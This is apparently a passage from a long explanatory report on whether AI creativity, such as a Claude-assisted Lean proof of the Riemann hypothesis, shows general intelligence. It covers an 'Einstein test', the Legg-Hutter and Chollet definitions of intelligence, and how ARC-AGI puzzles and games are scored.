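The most striking result came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day.

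In his own account, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. He had the idea of combining two techniques that already worked together in a much simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. So a human chose the line of attack on a 167-year-old question, and the model did a large part of the creative work after that.

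It is too early to say which of Boden's kinds of creativity the proof shows. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge says the argument descends from an older one for a related problem, which suggests a new connection. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

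Elon Musk responded to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Musk was judging the system by its best achievement and LeCun by the range of things it could do, so they were not disagreeing about the proof.

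LeCun's examples involve physical skills, so someone who thinks of general intelligence as purely mental could dismiss them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised an objection about Astra's ten results in August that is harder to dismiss. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* summarises his argument that mathematics gives a model right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited practice problems, while cancer research, military strategy and most everyday decisions do not. Success in mathematics is therefore poor evidence of success elsewhere.

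Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, is far more alarmed than Marcus but describes the ability similarly. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test. That ability would extend well beyond mathematics, but it would not cover tasks with no quick and reliable test, such as devising a new theory of gravity in 1911.

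The results of 2026 show that AI no longer has to be built for a single domain to produce work of this quality, but they don't settle the argument, because the same models remain uneven. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra a record score on mathematics in September 2026 but places it slightly behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, a closely related field. That comparison doesn't cover more distant tasks, such as planning a wedding, which Understanding AI suggests might still be difficult for such models.

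### Why novelty is cheap

Shalyt and colleagues consider AI already creative, citing move 37, the unit distance result and the Jacobian counterexample. They observe that novelty is easy to produce in a sufficiently large search space. They think AI still lacks judgement about which new ideas are worth pursuing. A physicist has to estimate how hard an idea will be to work out, whether it is likely to be useful and whether any test could refute it. Shalyt and colleagues describe this as a ratio of payoff to effort.

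Good physicists develop a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing but seldom write it down, so models have little text from which to learn it. Training also tends to move a model's answers towards the consensus of a field, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to nearly everyone at first. Einstein kept working on relativity for a decade, but a model that abandons ideas whenever they conflict with the literature would have dropped it.

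The disagreement with Boden is partly about what "creativity" means. If creativity requires value as well as novelty, then recognising which ideas are valuable is part of being creative, and current models lack some of it. Anthropic reports a small counterexample from the summer of 2026, when its staff asked Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a different result about the Riemann zeta function and offered to write it up as a paper. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product of the request. Claude had recognised that the unrequested result was worth reporting, although it recommended that a human specialist check it.

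To show what machines have not yet done, Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories.

| Category | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| A: a new solution or capability | Transistors | Predicting protein shapes and the weather |
| B: a new equation or law | Kepler's laws of planetary motion | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C: a new principle or mathematical framework | Calculus | None |

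General relativity belongs in category C, which is close to Boden's transformational creativity. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. The first exact solution of Einstein's equations is technically in category A, but it led physicists to black holes and changed how they understood the whole theory. A system does not have to be general to produce work in category A or B, since specialised programs produced most of the AI examples. The empty cell shows only what AI has achieved so far in physics, and the table does not cover the Riemann proof.

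*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical explanation of why a model's new ideas come mixed with false ones. The explanation rests on a rule, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species she has caught only once. So many one-off catches suggest that she has yet to see much of what is there, and the rule puts the chance that her next butterfly will be of a new species at about 200/1,000, or 20%.

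Uzunoglu and colleagues apply this to the statements in a model's training data. They call a statement that occurs there exactly once a monofact. The monofact rate μ is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, assuming one statement per document. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had earlier shown that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must make false statements at a rate of at least about μ. Kalai and Vempala treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Since most possible statements are false, a model could discover almost nothing under that assumption.

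The new study adds a frontier of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. Each has a probability of being true somewhere between α and β. Among the statements that a model makes from this frontier,

α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected falsehoods ≤ β/(1 − β)

If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery. If the chance is one in ten, it produces nine. Leaving out terms for poor calibration and limited data, the expected share of discoveries in everything the model produces is

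α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ share of discoveries ≤ βμ

where ρ is the proportion of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier and are almost all false. With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 1% and 10% of the output would be discoveries.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory by training models on data with deliberately varied monofact rates. Some models proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and others proposed changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of regulatory activity. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched an answer that became available only after the model's cutoff. In both families of models, a higher monofact rate led to more discoveries. The variety of the training data did not explain the effect. The effect weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less well calibrated.

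The researchers changed how many discoveries a model made by changing how often facts occurred in its training data, so a count of discoveries partly measures that data. There is no reason to think that this change made the model more general.

The theory fits a real Einstein test less well. It assumes that the training data contain only true statements, but the physics literature of 1911 contained many false claims about the aether. It also assumes a fixed set of possible statements. This suits exploratory discoveries, such as finding a new chemical formula, but a transformational discovery may introduce concepts that earlier scientists could not express.

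### What a pass would be worth

The strength of the inference from creativity to generality depends mainly on how often a narrow system would pass, where "narrow" means any system without general intelligence. Suppose that before the test there is a probability of 0.2 that a system is general, and that a general system would pass half the time. If a narrow system passes with probability q, then

P(general | pass) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × q)

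| Chance that a narrow system passes (q) | Probability of generality after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If q is 5%, a pass is strong evidence of generality. If q is 30%, a system that passes is still more likely to be narrow than general. Nobody knows the value of q, but the mathematical results should affect estimates of it. Someone who regards Claude and Astra as narrow has now seen narrow systems solve problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades, and should raise their estimate of how often a narrow system would pass an Einstein test. Someone who regards these models as general has less reason to change their estimate.

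A failure is informative in the upper rows of the table only because of the assumption that half of all general systems would pass. If general systems pass one time in a thousand and narrow ones never do, a failure lowers the probability of generality only from 0.2 to 0.1998.

The number of attempts also affects q. Imagine a program that varies known equations at random and has one chance in 10,000 of hitting on the right theory. In 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one hit is

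1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

If this counted as a pass, q would be 0.63. Even if every general system passed, a pass would then raise the probability of generality only from 0.2 to 0.28.

When a system produces many candidate theories and very few are right, much of the discovery depends on whoever selects the right one. Suppose a judge always recognises the right theory and wrongly accepts only 1% of the others. From 10,000 candidates, the judge would accept about 100 wrong theories and, on average, one right one, so an accepted theory would have only about a 1% chance of being correct. The examiners in an Einstein test would do better, but only because they already know the answer.

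In mathematics, a computer can pick out the valid proofs. The proof checker Lean accepts practically no false ones, so a system can generate thousands of failed arguments with almost no risk to the final result, which makes brute effort worthwhile. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars on the attempt. The agents presumably shared their work, so these were not 10,000 independent attempts. A physicist in 1911 had nothing like Lean. Experiments can rule theories out, but they are slow, and several incompatible theories may survive them for years.

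The protocol of Benrimoh and colleagues requires the system itself to announce when it has succeeded, so within a single run it must choose among its own results. This is a good rule, but it is less useful if developers can enter the same method thousands of times and publish the best run. The examiners should therefore report every run, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with theirs.

### The case against separating them

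The physicist David Deutsch rejects this separation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and a 2012 essay in *Aeon*, he argues that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations. An explanation, in his view, is an account of what is really there and why it behaves as it does. No amount of data contains such an account ready-made, so people have to guess explanations and then criticise their guesses. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations distinguishes people from animals and existing computer programs, and that anyone who has it can in principle come to understand anything that can be understood.

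Deutsch could answer both parts of the argument for separation. He could say that most people will never revolutionise physics, but they constantly create explanations. A child learning to talk, for example, has to guess what adults mean, because nobody can transfer the meanings directly. On this view, ordinary people have the creativity that matters, in Boden's personal sense. He could also say that AlphaGo and AlphaFold are not counterexamples, because a strong move or an accurate prediction is not an explanation. Shalyt and colleagues similarly distinguish prediction from understanding in physics, but they draw no conclusion from this about general intelligence.

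In the table's terms, Deutsch puts q close to zero for any discovery that is a new explanation. If he is right, a system that really devised general relativity would almost certainly be a general intelligence.

How much a pass in physics shows about general intelligence depends on Deutsch's claim that the ability to explain is all or nothing. If he is right, a system that can explain gravity can also learn to explain why a friend is upset or a business is losing money. If the ability can exist in one field and be absent in others, a pass in physics shows much less. Humans seem to support Deutsch, because anyone who can explain one thing can explain many. But human abilities developed together, in one kind of brain and through one kind of childhood. Machines may differ, and the uneven abilities of current models give some reason to expect that they will.

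Deutsch could reply that those models do not create explanations, and that a proof nobody understands explains nothing yet. That reply would be more persuasive if there were an agreed way to tell from a system's behaviour whether it had created an explanation or assembled one from pieces it had read. Zahavy faces the same difficulty in deciding what would count as the leap he thinks language models cannot make.

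Hassabis defends the high standard differently. 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article about Hassabis's October interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, that besides the breadth in his definition, he requires AGI above all to be capable of original thought. He dismisses high scores on fixed sets of questions as optimisation for narrow tasks. On this account, breadth and originality are separate requirements. An Einstein test would examine originality, and a system that passed would still have to demonstrate breadth.

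There is a good argument for including originality at Einstein's level in general intelligence. Hassabis's standard is the human brain, and a human brain produced Einstein's theories. If a kind of machine could never produce a theory like his, however many chances it had, it would be odd to say that it had all our cognitive abilities.

Discovering relativity is a standard for humanity as a whole, but an Einstein test examines one system. Einstein was one of well over a billion people alive at the time, all with different genes, educations and interests. Copies of a trained model are nearly identical, so running it a thousand times is more like giving one physicist a thousand attempts than consulting a thousand physicists. To compare machines with humanity, examiners would have to train many different systems by the same method and count the method as successful if any of them found the theory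 and recognised what it had found. Most of the systems would fail, but that would not make them less general than the physicists of 1911 who also failed.

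## Intelligence as efficiency of learning

A mathematical definition of general intelligence might offer a more direct way to measure it than an Einstein test does, because it would specify what a test has to measure. One well-known definition adds up a system's performance in every possible environment. Another is based on how little knowledge and practice the system needs to learn something new.

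### Performance in every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts in. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, then acts. In chess, for example, it would observe the board and might get a reward for winning.

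Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence". E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one.

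There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as correct because it follows from a simpler rule, and the weighting similarly favours agents that expect simple rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting assumes that simple environments matter most, and the mathematics alone cannot justify that assumption.

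Unlike the Einstein test, this definition includes breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue can only play chess, so it scores lower than a basic program that records which actions have brought rewards and mostly repeats the best ones. A system that could only discover general relativity would also score close to zero.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K(μ) means ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a definition rather than a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to build one from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

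The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes, but a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that a change of machine can bring the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum. It can also bring the score of any strategy a computer could follow arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their method gives enormous weight to an environment that gives an agent no further reward once it departs from the chosen strategy. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

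Such machines are contrived, so one could require a natural machine, such as one that a short program on some standard computer can imitate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the standard computer.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different objection, that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though nearly all environments are more complex. The imbalance may be less extreme, because the number of environments grows with complexity almost as fast as the weight of each one falls.

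The definition also leaves out much of what goes into learning. Legg and Hutter exclude computing power on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Slow learning lowers an agent's score, since the agent misses rewards while it learns, but the definition makes no adjustment for what the agent knew beforehand. An agent whose programmers had already worked out what to do in the simplest environments could score as well as one that had to find out for itself.

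### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes prior knowledge central to the definition of intelligence. Nobody is born able to play chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its developers may have supplied the skill. Chollet argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can produce as much skill at a task as they like. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. On this view, the significance of passing an Einstein test depends on how much knowledge the system started with and how much data it needed to pass.

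Chollet ranks systems by how far they can generalise beyond what they have encountered. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise, because nothing about the game is uncertain. One that has trained on many labelled photographs and can tell cats from dogs in new ones shows local generalisation. Broad generalisation would allow a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples outside biology.

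He also asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system. A training cutoff can make relativity new to a system, but not to its developers. Benrimoh and colleagues would keep the target secret from the developers, but those who have studied modern physics might still favour a design that suits it, such as one that handles curved geometry well.

### Chollet's formula

With one symbol changed for clarity, Chollet's formula is

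I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the examiners place on solving it. C is a curriculum, the whole series of situations, responses and feedback from which the system learns. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to level θ, each weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

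The other three terms are generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). Their definitions use H, which is another symbol for Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task at level θ. H(S) is its length, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X. If X contains most of the solution, H(S | X) is small.

P = [H(S) − H(S | system at start)] / H(S)

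E = Σ [H(S | system at step t) − H(S | system at step t, data at step t)] / H(S), summed over all steps

GD = H(S | shortest perfect training solution, system at start) / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the system contains when it starts. Irrelevant knowledge hardly affects P, so knowing a lot of botany barely raises a system's prior for chess.

Experience (E) is the relevant information that the training data offer and the system does not yet have. Noise and repetition of what the system has already learned add nothing to it. But if the system fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time it appears. In Chollet's example, a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten steps of a course, while a slow learner needs a hundred. All hundred steps count as experience for the slow learner, but only the first ten count for the fast one.

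GD is the share of the solution still missing given the starting system and the shortest program that gets all the training data right. (Chollet's text describes it as the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, as his argument requires.) In his example, a program has to label numbers true or false, and the training data are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on the next number, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest program that fits past data can therefore fail on new cases, and tasks where this happens have a high GD.

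### A worked example

Suppose that systems A and B learn a task equally well, A from 10 examples and B from 10,000. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 100 of those bits, so P is 0.1. Each example gives A 90 new bits, so its E is 10 × 90 / 1,000 = 0.9. B absorbs little from each example, so the same information is counted many times. Each example adds 0.29 bits on average, so B's E is 10,000 × 0.29 / 1,000 = 2.9. For both systems, GD is 0.4 and the other terms are 1.

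| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 examples | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B, 10,000 examples | 0.10 | 2.90 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| A with most of the solution built in, 10 examples | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With equal priors, A scores three times as high as B. B saw a thousand times as many examples as A but has only about three times as much experience in Chollet's sense, so the number of examples is a crude substitute for E.

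In the last row, A's developers have built in 950 of the 1,000 bits, and the ten examples supply the other 50. A still needs only ten examples, but its score is now less than a sixth of B's.

The reversal comes entirely from GD. If a system absorbs everything it sees, each built-in bit is one less to learn, so P + E stays at 1. But GD cannot exceed 1 − P (apart from a small constant), because 1 − P is the share of the solution the system lacks at the start, and adding the training solution can only reduce that share. A system that starts with 95% of the solution therefore has a GD of at most 0.05, however few examples it needs.

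### What a historical cutoff controls

In an Einstein test, an earlier training cutoff generally leaves more of the solution out of the training data. With a 1911 cutoff, for example, the data already include the equivalence principle. Hints in the examiners' questions and results supplied by the system's research assistants add to its experience.

The corpus counts as experience if the examiners start measuring from an untrained network. If they start from the finished model, what it learned from the corpus counts as prior knowledge, which lowers GD. Chollet's formula can therefore give the same language model two different scores for the same discovery.

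A cutoff date limits how recent a system's experience can be, but not how much of it the system can have. If one method needs a hundred times as much pre-1911 text as another to reach general relativity, both still pass. The cutoff also doesn't limit the number of attempts. If a system learns the result of an attempt, that result is additional experience. If the examiners instead pick the one correct theory out of 10,000 candidates, their choice supplies about 13 bits of information (log₂ 10,000) that the system did not have.

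GPT-1900, TypewriterLM and talkie were trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Someone who read 250 words a minute for four hours every day would read about 1.3 billion words in 60 years, or 1.7 billion tokens at an average of 1.3 tokens per word. GPT-1900's training text is about 13 times as long, TypewriterLM's 32 times and talkie's 150 times. If Einstein had read at that pace from the age of six, he would have read less than 0.6 billion tokens by the age of 26, when he published special relativity. Even 16 hours of reading a day for 80 years would come to only 9 billion tokens, less than half of GPT-1900's text.

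These ratios do not compare experience in Chollet's sense. Most of the newspapers and case law in talkie's training data is irrelevant to gravity, so it would add little to E. People also learn from seeing, handling things and talking, and are born with evolved priors. Still, if a model trained on this much text passed an Einstein test, its cutoff would not be evidence that it had learned as efficiently as a person.

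### Measuring priors and choosing tasks

Chollet's definition shares two faults with Legg and Hutter's. H is not computable, and it depends on the reference machine. The worked example avoids both problems only because its numbers are invented. A trained network adds another problem, because its knowledge is spread over billions of parameters and nobody can read directly from them how many bits relate to gravity.

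Chollet accepts that measuring priors in full would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing the priors each test assumes. For a test of humanlike intelligence, he would allow only what people seem to be born with: basic notions of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. This is sensible advice for designing puzzles, and Chollet followed it in his test, ARC. But it cannot work for an Einstein test, because a physicist needs a great deal of acquired knowledge to understand the problem.

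Other measures of intelligence are designed to be computable. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) builds one, the "g-index", on Chollet's framework. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, had earlier developed the C-Test, which consists of letter sequences. Legg and Hutter give the example a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g because two sequences alternate. Each item's difficulty is based on a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time, which makes the difficulty computable. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test taker only observes a pattern and never acts on anything. Chollet objects that one program generates all the items, so a developer who worked out that program could solve the whole test.

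Someone also has to choose the tasks and decide how much weight each gets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to a scope, and that the sensible scope for general AI is the range of tasks people can learn. He also wants designers to check statistically whether success on their benchmark correlates with success on real tasks. This is a fair answer to the objection that the choice of tasks is arbitrary, but it makes each claim about general intelligence depend on evidence from outside the test.

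*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) splits general intelligence into capability and generality. It defines generality as comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty. Suppose two systems each solve 50 of 100 tasks. One solves the 50 easiest, and the other solves half the tasks at every level of difficulty. The two are equally capable, but the first is more general. This definition captures Hassabis's complaint about jaggedness better than Chollet's formula does, provided that examiners can rate difficulty in a way that suits machines as well as people.

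### The cost of computing

A system could try a billion candidate programs on the same ten examples, and E would count only the examples. Chollet's formula therefore hardly distinguishes a quick insight from a month-long search on a warehouse full of computers. He acknowledges leaving out computing, time, energy and risk, and suggests that others could add them. In 2019 he considered efficient use of information the most useful target for research, and he thinks it is often a rough guide to energy and risk too.

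*A Matter of Time* (2026) includes more of the costs:

V × ΔK / (C_data + C_energy + C_dev + C_time)

ΔK is the competence a system gains, and the terms in the denominator measure the data, energy, development and time it requires. V reflects how well the system keeps itself viable, as a living thing must. The terms in the denominator have different units, so adding them requires a conversion rate between, say, training examples and kilowatt-hours, and a different rate could reverse the ranking of two systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a recent test in the series Chollet started, avoids this problem by counting only the actions a system takes in an unfamiliar environment. This makes people and machines easy to compare, but a system may do any amount of computing between actions.

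*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) changes the numerator to the explanatory knowledge a system gains, measured per unit of time, computing or samples. It counts only claims that do not follow from what the system already knew. The postulates of relativity would count in full, but deducing another consequence of Newton's laws would add nothing to the score. This measure is closer to what an Einstein test is meant to detect, and to Deutsch's view of intelligence, but someone still has to decide how much a new explanation should count.

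Legg and Hutter would leave all these resources out of the definition, as their example of the rat shows. Which side is right depends on the purpose. Measuring what a system can do doesn't require counting the resources it used, but those resources are useful evidence of how it did it, which is the disputed question when a system makes a discovery.

### Slow learners and systems that do not learn

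In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) objects that a learner that starts slowly may end up ahead. Suppose learner A's skill after n examples is 0.9 × (1 − e^(−n/10)), and learner B's is 1 − e^(−n/100). A reaches 0.8 after about 22 examples, while B needs about 161. But A can never exceed 0.9, and B reaches 0.95 after about 300 examples.

Chollet had already addressed such cases by proposing to compare systems only at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach. By this rule, A is more efficient at 0.8, and the systems cannot be compared at 0.95. A second version of his formula uses the highest level each system can reach.

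Chen also argues that, because children learn better than adults, the definition implies that human intelligence declines with age. Chollet could accept this, because he is interested in what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, rather than crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. Chen is mistaken in claiming that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing power, since the formula divides by experience.

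Some definitions do not require learning. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce with the length of its description. A lookup table does badly because each new answer makes its description longer. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model which reliably gives correct answers in some field is intelligent in that field, even if its parameters are frozen and it can no longer learn. Chollet would call such a model a product of intelligence. If a frozen model derived general relativity, he would credit the process that produced the model, including the training method and the developers' own knowledge.

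Chollet's reply about slow learners is consistent, but for scientific discovery, the highest level a system can reach often matters more than how quickly it passes a lower one. Einstein took eight years to get from the equivalence principle to his field equations, which doesn't diminish the theory. An Einstein test sets a very high level of skill and ignores the resources a system uses to reach it. Chollet's measure accounts for some of those resources, but it can compare systems only at levels they can all reach.

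## How ARC-AGI measures the learning of unfamiliar tasks

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that Chollet started in 2019 to put his definition of intelligence into practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, now develops and runs the tests. Nobody can calculate the terms of his formula, so the designers control them roughly by making puzzles that require only basic knowledge, giving the test taker very little to learn from, and trying to make each puzzle unlike the others.

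### A grid puzzle

In the first two versions, a puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after some change, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. People see the colours, but language models usually receive the grid as numbers. In this invented example, 0 stands for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

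```
Before            After
0 3 3 3 0 0       0 3 3 3 0 0
0 3 0 3 0 0       0 3 4 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 0       0 3 3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Several rules fit this pair. The rule might turn yellow the centre of every green square, any cell with green on all four sides, or any area enclosed by green. A second pair could show a large, irregular green loop with its whole interior turned yellow, which rules out the first two. A third could show a green loop with a gap, whose interior stays empty. The new grid might contain several loops, some broken, and the test taker has to get every cell right.

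Solving this requires an idea of what an object is and of the difference between inside and outside. These are among the inborn notions, called core knowledge by psychologists, that Chollet would allow. For the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* adds intuitive physics, such as gravity and bouncing. The designers exclude letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Even with these limits, a system can have more relevant knowledge than the puzzle requires.

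The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles require longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. According to ARC Prize (2025), at least two people solved each puzzle within the permitted two attempts. eWeek lists 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, two of which the foundation keeps private.

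### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games, which the foundation calls environments. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The official prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

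One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only coloured cells. Pressing a key and comparing the grid before and after could show which object the player controls, and bumping into things would show which cells are walls. The player also has to find out what guards and patrols do and where the patrols will go next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra did this when it could write and run its own programs. It wrote a program for navigating the maze, then one for the rules of combat and another for the patrols' movements. Another program compared the predictions with what happened.

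A player who fails a level can restart it, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a restart counts as an action. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The first level is an easy tutorial, and in one public game random play wins it once in 355 attempts, which is above the designers' general limit of one in 10,000. The designers also treat two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions.

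### Human players and the score

Ten members of the public tried each game in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they encountered it. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

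The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. A score on the public games is poor evidence of learning, since the ARC Prize Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The foundation also reports that one competitor found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to results on the hidden ones.

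The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. For a level that people complete in h actions and the system completes in a,

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

The baseline h is the median among the people who completed that level, taking the higher number of actions when there are two in the middle. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more:

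game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where S₁ is the score on the first level, and so on. A system that completes only some levels cannot score more than their share of the total weight. (The 1.15 limits the reward for beating people. The foundation describes the most a level can earn as 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%.) The benchmark score is the average over all games.

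Suppose a system plays a five-level game as follows.

| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 |

Its score for the game is (1 + 1.28 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 27%, although it completed four of the five levels. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that infers a game's rules as a program, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, so real games average about seven levels. In official tests, a run ends if the system takes five times as many actions on a level as people did, because it could then score only 4% on that level.

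Before the release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that this score would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. But the action count includes moves that carry out a plan as well as moves that explore. Suppose a level takes 40 moves for someone who already knows the rules. A person who completes it in 50 used 10 to explore, and a system that takes 60 used 20. The system needed twice as much exploration but scores (50/60)², or 69%.

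### The rise in scores

The best entry in a 2020 competition scored about 20% on the first version of ARC-AGI, and by early 2024 the best scores had reached only about 34%. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists several models at 98.5%, and scores on the later versions have risen faster than they did on the first.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3.0% | – |
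| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
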